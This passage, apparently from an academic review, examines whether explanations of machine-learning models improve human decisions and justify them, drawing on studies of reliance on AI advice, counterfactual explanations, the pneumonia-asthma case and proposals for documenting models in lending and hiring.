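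Suppose the officer alone is right about 70% of applications and the model about 85%, and their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 applications, both are right about 595, only the model is right about 255, only the officer is right about 105, and both are wrong about 45. If the officer settled all 360 disagreements correctly, the bank would decide 955 applications correctly, or 95.5%, compared with 85% for the model alone. In practice the gain would be smaller, because applications that are hard for the officer are often hard for the model too.

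Most of the gain depends on the officer knowing when to defer to the model. An officer who settled disagreements by tossing a coin would get 775 applications right, 75 fewer than by always following the model. Even an officer who never gave up a correct answer would have to accept more than 150 of the model's 255 corrections to do better than the model alone.

### How people use advice without explanations

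People accept far fewer corrections than that. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake news and predicting re-arrest. People adopted the model's answer in only 34% of cases where it correctly contradicted them, and kept their own correct answer in 80% of cases where it wrongly contradicted them. At these rates, the loan officer would get about 766 of the 1,000 applications right, which is more than the officer's 700 alone but fewer than the model's 850 alone.

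*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Berger and colleagues note that advice tends to improve people's own decisions, but rarely enough to match the better of the two.

Buijsman's leading example is weaker evidence than it looks. Schemmer and colleagues asked 199 people to judge whether hotel reviews were fake. In the group that received advice without explanations, accuracy fell from 55.5% before the advice to 53.9% after it. Buijsman takes this to show that people wasted the advice of a model that was 86% accurate. But the researchers had chosen sixteen reviews so that the model was right about eight and wrong about eight, which means that anyone who always followed its advice would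 have scored 50%.

The experiment shows that people could not tell good advice from bad. They kept a correct first answer in 71.9% of the cases where the model wrongly contradicted them, and an incorrect one in 70.4% of the cases where the model was right. Schemmer and colleagues regard the first figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but because the two rates are so close, people were probably just reluctant to change their minds.

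The opposite worry is that good advice makes people careless. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* begins with a simple mathematical model in which more accurate AI can lead to worse decisions. Suppose that checking a job application always reveals the right answer, but a recruiter will make the effort only if the risk of a mistake is above 20%. If the AI is right 75% of the time, the recruiter checks and gets every decision right. If it is right 85% of the time, the recruiter accepts its answers without checking, so only 85% of the decisions are right.

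To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 applications each and select candidates on mathematical ability alone. The applications used data from an international survey that had measured people's mathematical skills, so each decision had a correct answer. Some recruiters worked without AI. The others received AI recommendations that were correct about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and they were told roughly how accurate their AI was.

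| AI's accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% |
| About 75% | 75.4% |
| About 85% | 74.4% |
| 100% | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the 75% model spent about ten seconds longer on each application than those without AI, who averaged 20 seconds. Recruiters with the 85% model spent no extra time. This supports the claim about effort. But the difference in accuracy between the two groups with AI could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). It came close to statistical significance only on a ten-point score that also counted how confident the recruiters were. Buijsman's statement that recruiters with the more accurate system "did worse overall" is therefore too strong. The theory also depends on effort leading to the right answer, but recruiters who worked without AI were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

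Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, concludes instead from the same figures that people should be removed from simple prediction tasks like this one. Recruiters with the 85% model would have been right 85% of the time if they had always accepted its recommendations, so their own input lowered their accuracy by about ten points. He also points out that the instructions gave the better model warmer praise as well as a higher accuracy figure, so nobody can tell which of these changed the recruiters' behaviour.

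Telling people how accurate a model is has surprisingly little effect on how often they follow it. The recruiters with perfect advice had read that it was right in more than 99% of cases, but they still rejected about 15% of it. In an experiment by Yin and colleagues (2019) that Buijsman describes, people agreed with a model 81% of the time if they had heard it was 95% accurate, and 75% of the time if they had heard 60%.

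Buijsman is therefore right that the accuracy of a model can differ from the accuracy of the decisions people make with it. Someone who cares only about outcomes could still agree with Collins that the bank should let the model decide. So Buijsman's argument for explanations works only if there is a reason besides outcomes to keep a person in charge, such as a legal duty or the need for someone to answer for the decision. It also depends on evidence that explanations would help that person.

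### What explanations add to advice

In early experiments, people who received a model's advice with explanations did better than people working alone, which seemed to show that explanations improve decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reexamined those studies in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* and found that in all eight results they tabulated, the model alone would have done better than the person with its help. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the model 87.0%, and people with the model's help 74.6%. An explanation could improve such a result just by persuading people to defer to the model more often.

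Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally good, so that people could not do better simply by deferring to the model. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Some participants saw only the model's answer and its confidence, meaning its estimate of the chance that it was right. Others also saw explanations. For the reviews, these were mostly words that LIME had picked out as influential.

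On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time. Those who also saw highlighted words were right 88% of the time, which was not significantly different. In the other two tasks, adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy either. Sentences that one of the researchers had selected by hand helped no more than the words LIME selected, so the lack of improvement cannot be entirely due to LIME misrepresenting the model's reasoning.

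Two effects roughly cancelled out in the averages. Explanations of the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right but, for beer reviews and logic questions, less accurate when it was wrong. For book reviews, explanations helped people reject wrong answers. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the model's mistakes on those reviews were so obvious that participants learned to be wary of it.

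The hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues gives a more favourable result. Half of the participants saw LIME's highlighted words with the advice. They accepted 38.9% of the model's corrections, compared with 29.6% in the group without explanations. They kept their correct answers in 69.5% of cases, compared with 71.9%, a difference that could easily be chance. So they were somewhat better at telling good advice from bad, but the evidence is thin because the increase in accepted corrections was only just significant (p = 0.05). Final accuracy was 56.3% with explanations and 53.9% without, not a significant difference.

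Explanations can also raise accuracy without helping anyone recognise a mistake. In the example of the 1,000 loan applications, an explanation might make the officer ten percentage points more likely to switch to the model's answer, regardless of who is right. The officer would then gain about 26 correct decisions from the 255 cases in which only the model was right, and lose about 11 from the 105 in which only the officer was. The net gain of 15 would come from persuasion alone, and it depends on the model being right in most disagreements. If the model made many mistakes about some group of applicants, the same explanation would lead the officer to repeat more of those mistakes.

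Recent work suggests that explanations often make people rely more on a model without helping them tell good advice from bad. Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people to judge the prices of used cars with help from a model that combined separate assessments of the photographs and the technical details. Plain-language explanations made people's decisions more accurate, but only because people followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Some participants also saw the two separate assessments. When these agreed, people followed the model more, even though the researchers had set it to be right 75% of the time whether they agreed or not. Conflict between the assessments did not change how much people followed the model.

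Mishra and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved performance but adding explanations did not improve it further. In one of the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, dermatologists made no better diagnoses when advice came with explanations than when it came alone.

Explanations written by language models seem to have the same effect. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment in which such explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Citing sources reduced overreliance, as did visible inconsistencies in the incorrect explanations. The paper also reports a test of three other measures, including a standing disclaimer, on 400 people. All three reduced overreliance in some settings but generally did not improve appropriate reliance.

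Telling people a model's accuracy can sometimes help them more than an explanation does. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), Lai and Tan tested several kinds of help with hotel reviews on 80 people each. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed the results and found that people who had been given the model's accuracy were better at telling when to follow it than people who saw a heatmap of influential words. The paper's proposed reason is that an accuracy figure, unlike a heatmap, contains information about how often the advice is correct. This result favours Krishnan over Buijsman, although the experiment by Yin and colleagues suggests that people make only modest use of such figures.

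### Whether understanding the model would help

Buijsman accepts that current explanations do little to improve decisions, but does not think this counts against explanation in general. In several of these studies, people also failed to learn how the model worked, since they could not predict its output for new cases. Those studies therefore don't show whether people would make better decisions if they did understand the model.

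In one large set of experiments, explanations did help people understand the model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a model. The model multiplied each feature by a fixed number, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, and added up the results. Some participants saw these numbers and others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two features or eight, but its predictions were the same, so any difference in participants' behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

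People who saw the numbers of the two-feature model were better at guessing what it would predict, so they understood it better. But they followed it no more closely than people who saw only the outputs of the eight-feature model, even though following it more closely would have made their estimates more accurate. In the first experiment they also reported more confidence in its predictions, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this did not show in their decisions, and the second experiment did not find the same difference in confidence.

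Seeing how the model worked made one kind of mistake harder to correct. The last flat had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it much too high because it didn't account for this odd layout. Everyone who had the model's help overestimated the price, but people who could see how it worked stayed closer to its figure than people who could not. The researchers suspected that the extra information had distracted participants from the flat itself. When they added a note that the flat was unusual, the difference nearly disappeared.

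These results also affect Rudin's case for interpretable models. The explanation in this experiment was the model itself, so it was faithful, and people still didn't use it to catch the model's error. But the participants were members of the public who had practised on ten flats. A loan officer who works with the same scorecard for years might learn where it goes wrong, though the bank would have to test this.

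Explanations seem to help when they make an answer easier to check. Buijsman cites studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) and de Jong and colleagues (2025), in which explanations designed to make checking easier reduced overreliance and improved performance. If the officer is told "the file shows a missed payment in March", they can check that payment and may find that it belongs to someone else. If they are told "Missed payment: 50 points", they learn what the model did but still have to work out whether it was right to do so. Ease of checking would also explain how cited sources affect readers of language models' answers. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying less on the AI, while people who made more use of its explanations reported relying on it more. These are correlations,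 so it may be that cautious people looked at the evidence more.

Buijsman also describes an experiment by Spatola (2024), in which people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either answers alone or answers with explanations. Those who saw only answers relied on the chatbot more, and continued to after its accuracy dropped. The explanations seem to have kept people alert, which is the opposite of what Bansal and colleagues observed. The effect of an explanation therefore depends on the task and on what the explanation contains.

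How people feel about a system doesn't show whether explanations improve their decisions. Afroogh and colleagues distinguish trust, which is psychological confidence in a system, from reliance, which is practical dependence on it. In Schemmer's study, explanations changed how often participants accepted the model's corrections but did not change their ratings of trust. In Bansal and colleagues' beer review task, 70% of the people given the most elaborate explanations called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, but the group given explanations was not significantly more accurate.

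Buijsman adds that explanations could improve outcomes after the decision, by helping people challenge faulty reasoning and helping engineers repair the model. This is plausible, though Buijsman concedes that the hope for repairs may be partly wishful thinking. Engineers can often do little about a known fault except retrain the model on different data.

### Giving opaque models a different role

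Since explanations of opaque models are not yet good enough, Buijsman proposes to change what the models are for. They should not recommend the decision that a person then has to accept or reject. They should do some other part of the work, so that a person can explain the final decision without mentioning the model. If an opaque adviser nevertheless produced better results than the alternatives, Buijsman accepts that there would be no objection to it on grounds of outcomes. Buijsman gives three examples:

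- A system for suspected sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, proposes possible diagnoses and the tests that would best tell them apart. Doctors then diagnose the patient from the test results.
- In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and one AI system read the scans independently, instead of the usual two radiologists. If either suspected cancer, the patient went on to further tests.
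- A health insurer's model approves claims that score highly enough. Employees examine all the others without any help from the model.

The Swedish trial found more cancers and saved radiologists' time. But if only the AI flagged a scan, the radiologist who saw nothing suspicious cannot explain why the woman had to come back. Buijsman answers that the final diagnosis does not depend on the AI, which is true but does not explain the recall. The sepsis system could also mislead doctors, because a doctor who relies on its list of tests may never order one that the list omits. Buijsman notes that the arrangement depends on doctors keeping their skill at choosing tests.

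Berger and colleagues provide a broader test of Buijsman's proposal, although they did not set out to examine it. In their scheme, a person and a model judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the model's answer. Somebody has therefore reached every final decision unaided and can give reasons for it. Berger and colleagues calculated how accurate the scheme would have been on the ten datasets and compared it with giving people the model's advice. The scheme was more accurate on all ten, and by 4.45 percentage points when they pooled the data.

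They made the same comparison for people who had received advice with explanations, using another 50,000 decisions. The scheme was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equal in two and worse in three. All three of the worse results came from the task of spotting fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right only 51.1% of the time, so a second opinion from them was little better than a guess.

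For the loan officer who is right 70% of the time and the model that is right 85%, the scheme's accuracy is easy to calculate. Assume that a second officer is as good as the first and that all errors are independent. The final decision is right if both the first officer and the model are right, or if exactly one of them is and the second officer agrees with that one:

(0.70 × 0.85) + (0.70 × 0.15 × 0.70) + (0.30 × 0.85 × 0.70) = 0.847

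So the bank would decide about 847 of 1,000 applications correctly, compared with about 766 if the officer saw the model's advice and responded as people did in the ten datasets. The model alone would get 850 right, so the bank would lose little accuracy by keeping a person responsible for every decision. But 847 is still far below the 955 that perfect use of the advice would allow.

The scheme needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. When the model was wrong, the scheme did about 12 points worse than ordinary advice, because the second person often made the same mistake as the model. It did better overall because the models were right 77% of the time. A hospital that worried more about a model's rare errors than about its own doctors' frequent ones might reasonably prefer to give the doctors advice. Berger and colleagues recombined decisions that people had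 already made in other studies, so nobody yet knows how the scheme would work among coworkers who know that a second opinion will follow.

This evidence supports keeping people's judgments independent of the model. Berger and colleagues measured only accuracy, so it does not show whether the resulting explanations are good. It also does not cover the insurer's arrangement, where a person decides alone on every case the model does not approve. A bank using that arrangement could let the model approve strong applications and have an officer assess the rest without seeing a score. An officer could then explain every refusal. But refusals would be only as accurate as the officers are without help, and the officers would know that the model had not approved any of the files they received.

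## Whether an explanation shows that a decision is justified

An officer who decides without a score can give the applicant a reason for every refusal, but it may be a bad reason. An accurate explanation of a model's decision can also give a bad reason. "The bank refused the loan because you use Internet Explorer" could be completely accurate, and the applicant would still want to know why a bank should care about browsers. Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* says that most research on explainability aims to let people assess whether an automated decision is justified. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) argues that people need an explanation of the model to make this assessment, but that it is often not enough, because it describes the rule and leaves them to guess why the rule holds.

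### Inscrutable and nonintuitive models

Selbst and Barocas begin by setting aside two of critics' complaints about models that also apply to people. One is that models are secret, but a bank can also keep its loan officers' criteria secret for the same reasons. The other is that only experts can read a model's source code, but few patients could check a radiologist's reading of a scan either.

They argue that machine learning is distinctive because its models can be inscrutable and nonintuitive. A model is inscrutable if its rules are too numerous, complex and interdependent for a person to follow. A model is nonintuitive if it relies on a statistical relationship that has no familiar explanation, even when the rule itself is easy to understand.

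Four mathematical properties make a model hard to follow:

- In a nonlinear model, the same change in a feature does not always have the same effect. An extra £5,000 of income might add ten points for someone who earns £20,000 and one point for someone who earns £80,000.
- In a non-monotonic model, raising a feature sometimes raises the output and sometimes lowers it. A second credit card might improve an applicant's score and a fifth might damage it.
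- In a discontinuous model, a tiny change can make the output jump. A debt of £10,000 might cost twenty points more than a debt of £9,999.
- A model with many dimensions uses many features. People can draw a graph of two or three quantities, but nobody can picture thirty.

To judge whether someone can follow a model, Selbst and Barocas use a test from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton. A model is simulatable if a person can run it in their head. Someone who can work out the model's output for any case understands it completely in this sense, while someone who can say only how a few features affect the output understands it partly. The loan scorecard passes easily, and so does the rule that refuses an applicant only if both a missed payment and high debt are on file. That rule is nonlinear, but it has only four combinations to remember. Twenty such flags that could interact in any way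 would produce 1,048,576 combinations.

Being able to simulate a model does not help anyone understand why its rules hold. Anybody can apply the rule "add two points if the applicant uses Firefox" without knowing why Firefox users would be more likely to repay their loans. Selbst and Barocas borrow an example of a nonintuitive rule from the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who imagined marketers choosing which shoes to advertise to people based on the fruit they eat for breakfast. Conversely, a model might use only income, debts and payment history, which plainly matter to a lender, but combine them in ways that nobody can follow.

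Critics often trace such rules to machine learning's reliance on mere correlation, and want models to use only causes. Selbst and Barocas doubt that this would make the rules easier to judge. A person's behaviour can depend on mood, sleep, food and much else, so a true causal account of it might be as strange as any correlation.

### Explanation as respect

Selbst and Barocas find three reasons in the literature for explaining models: to respect the person affected, to help that person get a better result, and to let people evaluate the basis of the decision.

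The usual illustration of what respect requires is Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which a faceless bureaucracy makes serious decisions about people who can neither understand nor influence them. Tom Tyler's research on procedural justice found that people consider a legal proceeding fairer and more tolerable if they are treated with respect, even when they lose. Selbst and Barocas accept that explanations have this value, but add that this value gives little guidance on what sort of explanation to offer or how much accuracy to give up for it.

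Tyler's finding also has a worrying implication. If respectful treatment makes people more willing to accept a loss, a courteous explanation could make them more willing to accept an unjustified rule.

### Counterfactuals as shortest distances

An explanation can enable action by telling people what would have changed the result. Wachter and colleagues turn the search for a counterfactual into a problem of finding the shortest distance. Treat each application as a point in a space with one axis for each feature. Somewhere in that space is a boundary between refusals and approvals, and the counterfactual is the nearest point on the other side. To find it, a program looks for the altered application x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

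λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

In this formula, x is the real application, x′ is the altered one, f is the model and y′ is the score the applicant needed. The first term is a penalty for missing that score, and the program keeps raising λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′. The second term, d, is the distance between x and x′, without which the program could propose changing everything in the application.

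The difficulty is in measuring d, because pounds of income and missed payments have no common unit. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature k by how much that feature usually varies, and adding up the results:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MAD stands for median absolute deviation. If the MAD of income is £10,000, half of past applicants earned within £10,000 of the median. Adding up absolute differences instead of squared ones tends to produce counterfactuals that change only one or two features, which makes them easier to explain.

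The applicant with £30,000 and one missed payment could have passed the scorecard with £45,000 or with a clean record. Suppose the median absolute deviation (MAD) among the bank's customers is £10,000 for income and 1 for missed payments. Dividing each change by its MAD gives the income route a length of 15,000 / 10,000 = 1.5 and the payment route a length of 1, so the bank would mention the payment. If another bank used the same scorecard but its customers' incomes varied more, with a MAD of £20,000, the income route would have a length of 0.75, and that bank would tell the same applicant to earn more. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, object that these lengths do not reflect how hard each change would be for this applicant.

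A poor choice of distance can also produce nonsense. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, college grades and entrance exam score, then asked what changes would have given each student an average prediction. With plain squared distances, the answer for one student was to raise a college grade average from 2.7 to 8.4, on a scale that normally stops at about 4. With distances scaled by the MAD, the answer was to keep the same college grades and raise the exam score from 18.3 to 34.9.

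Even a sensible distance assumes that people can change one feature without changing the others. Barocas and colleagues illustrate the problem with income and time in the current job. Suppose a lender gives one point for every £1,000 of income and five for every year in the job, and requires 45 points. An applicant who earns £30,000 and has been in the job for two years gets 40 points, so "£35,000 would have been enough" is true. The applicant follows this advice and moves to a job that pays £36,000, but now has only 36 points because time in the job has reset to zero. Staying another year and getting a £1,000 raise would have brought 46 points and the loan. The explanation was accurate but left out time in the job, which the applicant needed to keep.

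Barocas and colleagues identify further assumptions of this kind. Lenders retrain their models, so the advice may be out of date by the time someone has followed it. If the model is non-monotonic, an applicant who gets halfway to the target, or overshoots it, may end up worse off than before. Someone advised to stay in a job may have good reason to leave it, such as better health insurance elsewhere. Lenders also set interest rates, so they have to choose which loan their advice is for. A lender could tell applicants how to qualify for the loan that earns it the most, and they might never learn that a cheaper one was within reach.

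These problems are difficult to fix. To tailor advice to an applicant, the lender would have to know about their health, family and plans, which would invade their privacy. The lender could offer many counterfactuals, or a tool for trying out changes, but an applicant with enough answers could reconstruct the model. Few lenders would allow that. Barocas and colleagues want lenders to at least disclose how they generate their explanations. They also suggest exploring a legal duty to act in the applicant's interest, like the one lawyers owe their clients.

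Selbst and Barocas have the more basic reservation that advice on how to get a better result makes applicants responsible for adapting to a rule that its designers perhaps ought to change. Useful advice can even hide what is wrong with a rule. For two black students in the law school example, the nearest counterfactual included being white. Students can't change their race, so a system built to give practical advice would leave that out, although it is the best evidence in the example that the network treated people differently by race. Wachter and colleagues also warn against drawing conclusions from the absence of such evidence. For the same network, none of the white students' counterfactuals involved race.

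### What intuition can settle

The remaining reason to explain a model is to let people evaluate its rules. The legal scholar Pauline Kim argued in 2017 that if a model is interpretable, people can at least discuss whether the grounds for its decisions are acceptable. Selbst and Barocas examine how that discussion would go in several cases.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the most famous example, a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. Given one patient who died and one who survived, a network assigned the higher risk to the one who died 86% of the time on one dataset, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simpler method. But another program, which learned readable rules from the data,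 produced the rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

Anyone who knows that asthma affects breathing would suspect this rule, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds in lecture slides that people with asthma also tended to seek help sooner. Sending them home because of this pattern would have taken away the treatment that was keeping them alive. The team knew how to correct a network's handling of asthma, but they chose logistic regression because they could not tell what other dangerous patterns a network contained.

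Selbst and Barocas next discuss an image model meant to tell wolves from huskies. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that it relied mainly on whether there was snow in the background. Even someone without expertise can see that snow is not a feature of the animal.

Intuition works in both cases because people understand the feature, already know something about it, and can tell a story about how the mistake happened. The story does not have to be true to be convincing. While writing their article, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about whether the wolves or the huskies had been standing in the snow, and they suspect the example would have been just as compelling the other way round.

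The choice of web browser is harder to judge. Government Executive's *People Who Use Firefox or Chrome Are Better Employees* (2015) reports that Cornerstone OnDemand, a recruitment software company, analysed data on about 50,000 people who had taken its 45-minute online job assessment. People who took it on a browser that had not come with their computer, such as Firefox or Chrome, stayed in their jobs about 15% longer than users of Safari or Internet Explorer, according to The Billfold's *The Subtle Economics of Facebook, Google, Firefox, and Chrome* (2015). They also performed better.

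The company's chief analytics officer explained this by saying that someone who installs Firefox is an informed consumer who has made an active choice. It is just as easy to suppose that people who took the test on a borrowed or library computer had to use whatever browser was there. If the officer is right, an employer using the rule would be rewarding initiative, but if the other explanation is right, the employer would be penalising people who cannot afford a computer. The rule is equally clear in both cases, so studying it further won't show which explanation is right.

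Selbst and Barocas also imagine that the pneumonia data had linked a patient's risk to skin cancer instead of asthma. Even a specialist might be unable to explain that link. It shouldn't be dismissed as an accident of the data, since machine learning is meant to find relationships that people have missed. But a hospital that trusted it could be repeating the asthma mistake without the warning sign.

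Real findings often fall between the obvious and the baffling. Two decades after the original project, Caruana and colleagues trained a new kind of interpretable model on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. The model adds up a separate curve for each feature and for some pairs of features, so doctors can inspect and correct each curve. On these data it was slightly more accurate than the opaque methods they compared it with. It showed that cancer raised the risk of death, which the researchers could readily explain, for example by drugs that weaken the immune system. But chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain each appeared to lower the risk. The researchers suspected that these patients, like those with asthma, had received earlier and more aggressive care, and planned to remove or edit the two curves only if further investigation confirmed this.

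This is strong evidence that inspecting how a model works is worthwhile. A later conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, explains that the 1990s team probably missed similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease because the rule-learning program produced no rules about them. The neural network had probably learned those patterns anyway.

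The pneumonia case also shows that a rule can be right for one purpose and wrong for another. Caruana (2022) points out that the unrepaired model works well for health insurers. An insurer wants to know how patients will fare with the care they usually get, and patients with asthma do fare better. A doctor who is deciding whether to provide that care needs to know what would happen without it. So Selbst and Barocas go too far when they call the asthma result "obviously wrong". They also dismiss the demand for causes too quickly, since the doctor needs a causal account of why these patients survived.

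### Barring relationships nobody can account for

Engineers who inspect their models for errors tend to remove relationships that are plainly wrong but keep strange ones that intuition can't judge. By contrast, according to Selbst and Barocas, Kim proposes that an employer's model should be illegal if it puts a protected group at a disadvantage and nobody can give a meaningful account of why its features predict good work.

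Grimmelmann and Westreich (2016), in *Incomprehensible Discrimination*, defend a similar rule in the form of a court judgment from an imaginary state populated by animals. A police department has built a model that predicts how well applicants will perform. It deleted species from the data before training, but since it adopted the model it has hired almost nobody but carnivores. Four officers represent the data:

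| Officer | Diet | Actual performance | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | Herbivore | 50 | 100 |
| Charles | Herbivore | 150 | 100 |
| Bert | Carnivore | 100 | 150 |
| Denise | Carnivore | 200 | 150 |

The predictions are correct on average, since officers with a prediction of 100 have an average performance of 100 and those with a prediction of 150 have an average of 150. But the model gives all carnivores one score and all herbivores another, so it provides no more information than an officer's diet would. If the department hires everyone who scores at least 120, it will hire applicants like Bert and reject applicants like Charles, who would have done the job better. The accuracy of the predictions doesn't rule out that the model inferred each applicant's species from other facts, such as their home address, and then predicted performance from species alone.

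The imaginary court therefore decides that when a model disadvantages a protected group, the employer has to show both that the model predicts performance and why it does. One factor in the model is an applicant's favourite song. The department could defend this factor with evidence that fast music gets officers to exercise more, which helps them catch criminals. Grimmelmann and Westreich put this burden on the employer because it has the data and chose to use the model.

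Selbst and Barocas object that a strange relationship may be legitimate. Taste in music and success at work might both depend on an unmeasured characteristic that has nothing to do with species. A rule that excludes whatever people can't explain would then discard a valid predictor. The rule could even preserve discrimination if the excluded feature would have narrowed the gap between groups.

There is some evidence that people's sense of which features are acceptable is a poor guide. Wachter and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Nina Grgic-Hlaca and others in which models that relied mostly on features people considered fair were slightly more racially biased, and less accurate.

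The objection is stronger against Kim's version than against Grimmelmann and Westreich's. If a plausible story were enough, the analytics officer's untested remark about informed consumers would justify the browser rule. Grimmelmann and Westreich ask for evidence, and an employer that identified the hidden characteristic could keep its model. Their rule also applies only where a protected group does worse, so it would not affect most strange relationships. The remaining dispute is over who should bear the consequences when nobody can find out why a model works, and Grimmelmann and Westreich have a good case that it shouldn't be the rejected applicants.

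### Asking how and why the model was built

Selbst and Barocas prefer to look for evidence outside the model. The people who built it made choices that may justify a rule or discredit it. Developers should therefore document the values and constraints that shaped the project, how these affected the model, and how the organisation turns outputs into decisions.

In lending, for example, a bank has to decide whether the model should predict defaults or profits, whether to pay for extra data on people whose limited credit history makes them hard to score, and how to use the result. One lender might reject everyone whose predicted chance of default is above 50%, while a credit union asks its staff to review everyone between 40% and 60%. A predatory lender could use the same predictions to find people with few alternatives and charge them more than their risk warrants. Nobody could discover the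 predation by examining the model, because it would be identical to the other lenders' model.

Selbst and Barocas illustrate the benefit of documentation with an imagined lawsuit. A lender scores applicants using social media data that predict default for no apparent reason, and journalists find that the scores disadvantage black applicants. Under a rule like Grimmelmann and Westreich's, a lawyer asks the lead engineer why social media should matter, the engineer can only answer that "the data says so", and the lender loses. With documentation, the engineer might be able to show that the team tested the model with and without the social media data and that including them reduced the racial gap. Or the records might show that more intuitive features would have worked as well but were very expensive to collect. Selbst and Barocas think a court should hear either answer, though they don't think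 either should automatically excuse the lender.

They describe two ways to give outsiders access to the records. A law could require a public impact statement, modelled on those for construction projects that affect the environment. The statement would set out which options the developers rejected and why, and invite comments. Alternatively, the records could stay private until a regulator or a court asked for them.

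The lawsuit is invented, so it does not show that documentation would expose bad rules in practice, but the pneumonia research offers some support for that claim. The new model's curve for heart rate had a strange shape, with high risk at very low and very high rates and no distinction between 40 and 120. Caruana and colleagues checked the data and found no heart rates recorded in that range. Whoever compiled the records had apparently entered zero for the 91% of patients whose heart rate was normal or unmeasured. Medical intuition would not have revealed this, but a note on how the hospital recorded heart rates would have. Caruana likewise warns in slides from 2022 that jumps in a curve at round numbers nearly always come from human, social or policy effects, and the model does not contain the explanation for them.

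In a less encouraging case, the Chicago police used a model to list the 400 people most likely to be involved in violent crime. According to Selbst and Barocas, the city sought funding for the project on the basis that these people would get more social services, but in the end only put them under surveillance. Having the purpose in writing let people see that the city had departed from it, but did not stop the city from doing so.

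Wachter and colleagues think that auditing results through large-scale statistical analysis is probably the best way to uncover systematic bias, and better than explaining individual decisions. Even in the imagined lawsuit, journalists discover the racial gap before anyone asks for documents. But a gap in the results does not reveal its cause. ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, for example, left open whether the model used race, which a trustworthy list of the model's features would have shown. None of these cases tests a legal duty to document, so the proposal rests mainly on argument.

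An obvious objection is that the organisation under scrutiny writes the documents. Barocas and colleagues similarly worry that whoever chooses what an explanation discloses to applicants can choose what serves their own interests. A lender could describe its careful tests at length and leave out the fairer model it rejected because of cost. Selbst and Barocas have a partial answer, which is that in a lawsuit the other side can demand internal papers and question engineers under oath. But applicants have to suspect something before they sue.

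Documentation may also discourage developers from looking for problems. Selbst and Barocas see an advantage in records that would show plaintiffs which alternatives the developers had considered, but a lender's lawyers could conclude that it is safer not to consider any. Grimmelmann and Westreich designed their rule with this danger in mind. Under their rule, an employer that has never examined its model is no better off, because it still has to explain why the model works.

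Their police department also shows that honest documentation can leave it unclear whether a model is predicting performance or detecting species. The department disclosed its training data, its measure of performance, how it built the model and where it set the threshold, and the court accepted that none of these choices was at fault. Selbst and Barocas concede that neither intuition nor documentation will be enough to assess some models, though they expect these to be far fewer than the models for which only intuition fails.

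The two proposals are compatible, because documentation supplies evidence and Grimmelmann and Westreich's rule determines who loses when that evidence is insufficient. Suppose an employer scores applicants partly by their browser, and the scores disadvantage an ethnic minority. A court applying both proposals could let the employer keep using browser data if the employer's records showed that scores without it had disadvantaged the minority more. If the records showed only that browser data made predictions more accurate, the employer would have to find out why or stop using it.

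## The argument that machines are held to a double standard

An employer that had to stop using browser data because nobody could account for it could still employ recruiters who judge applicants partly on first impressions. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, object to differences of this kind. They suspect that people ask too much of models because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Their argument has four premises:

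1. People cannot report the mental processes that produce their decisions.
2. The practical reasons people give, meaning the considerations they cite to justify what they did, are good enough anyway.
3. Models can supply something equivalent to those reasons.
4. How much transparency to demand should depend on what is at stake in a decision, not on whether a person or a machine makes it.

If all four are true, a bank should not have to explain its model's refusals in more depth than a loan officer explains their own. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, calls this kind of reasoning the equal opacity argument.

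Zerilli and colleagues think people should have a right to an explanation of automated decisions, and they dispute only what form it should take. The first premise rests on psychological research into how often people mistake their own motives. The second and third depend on what an explanation has to contain.

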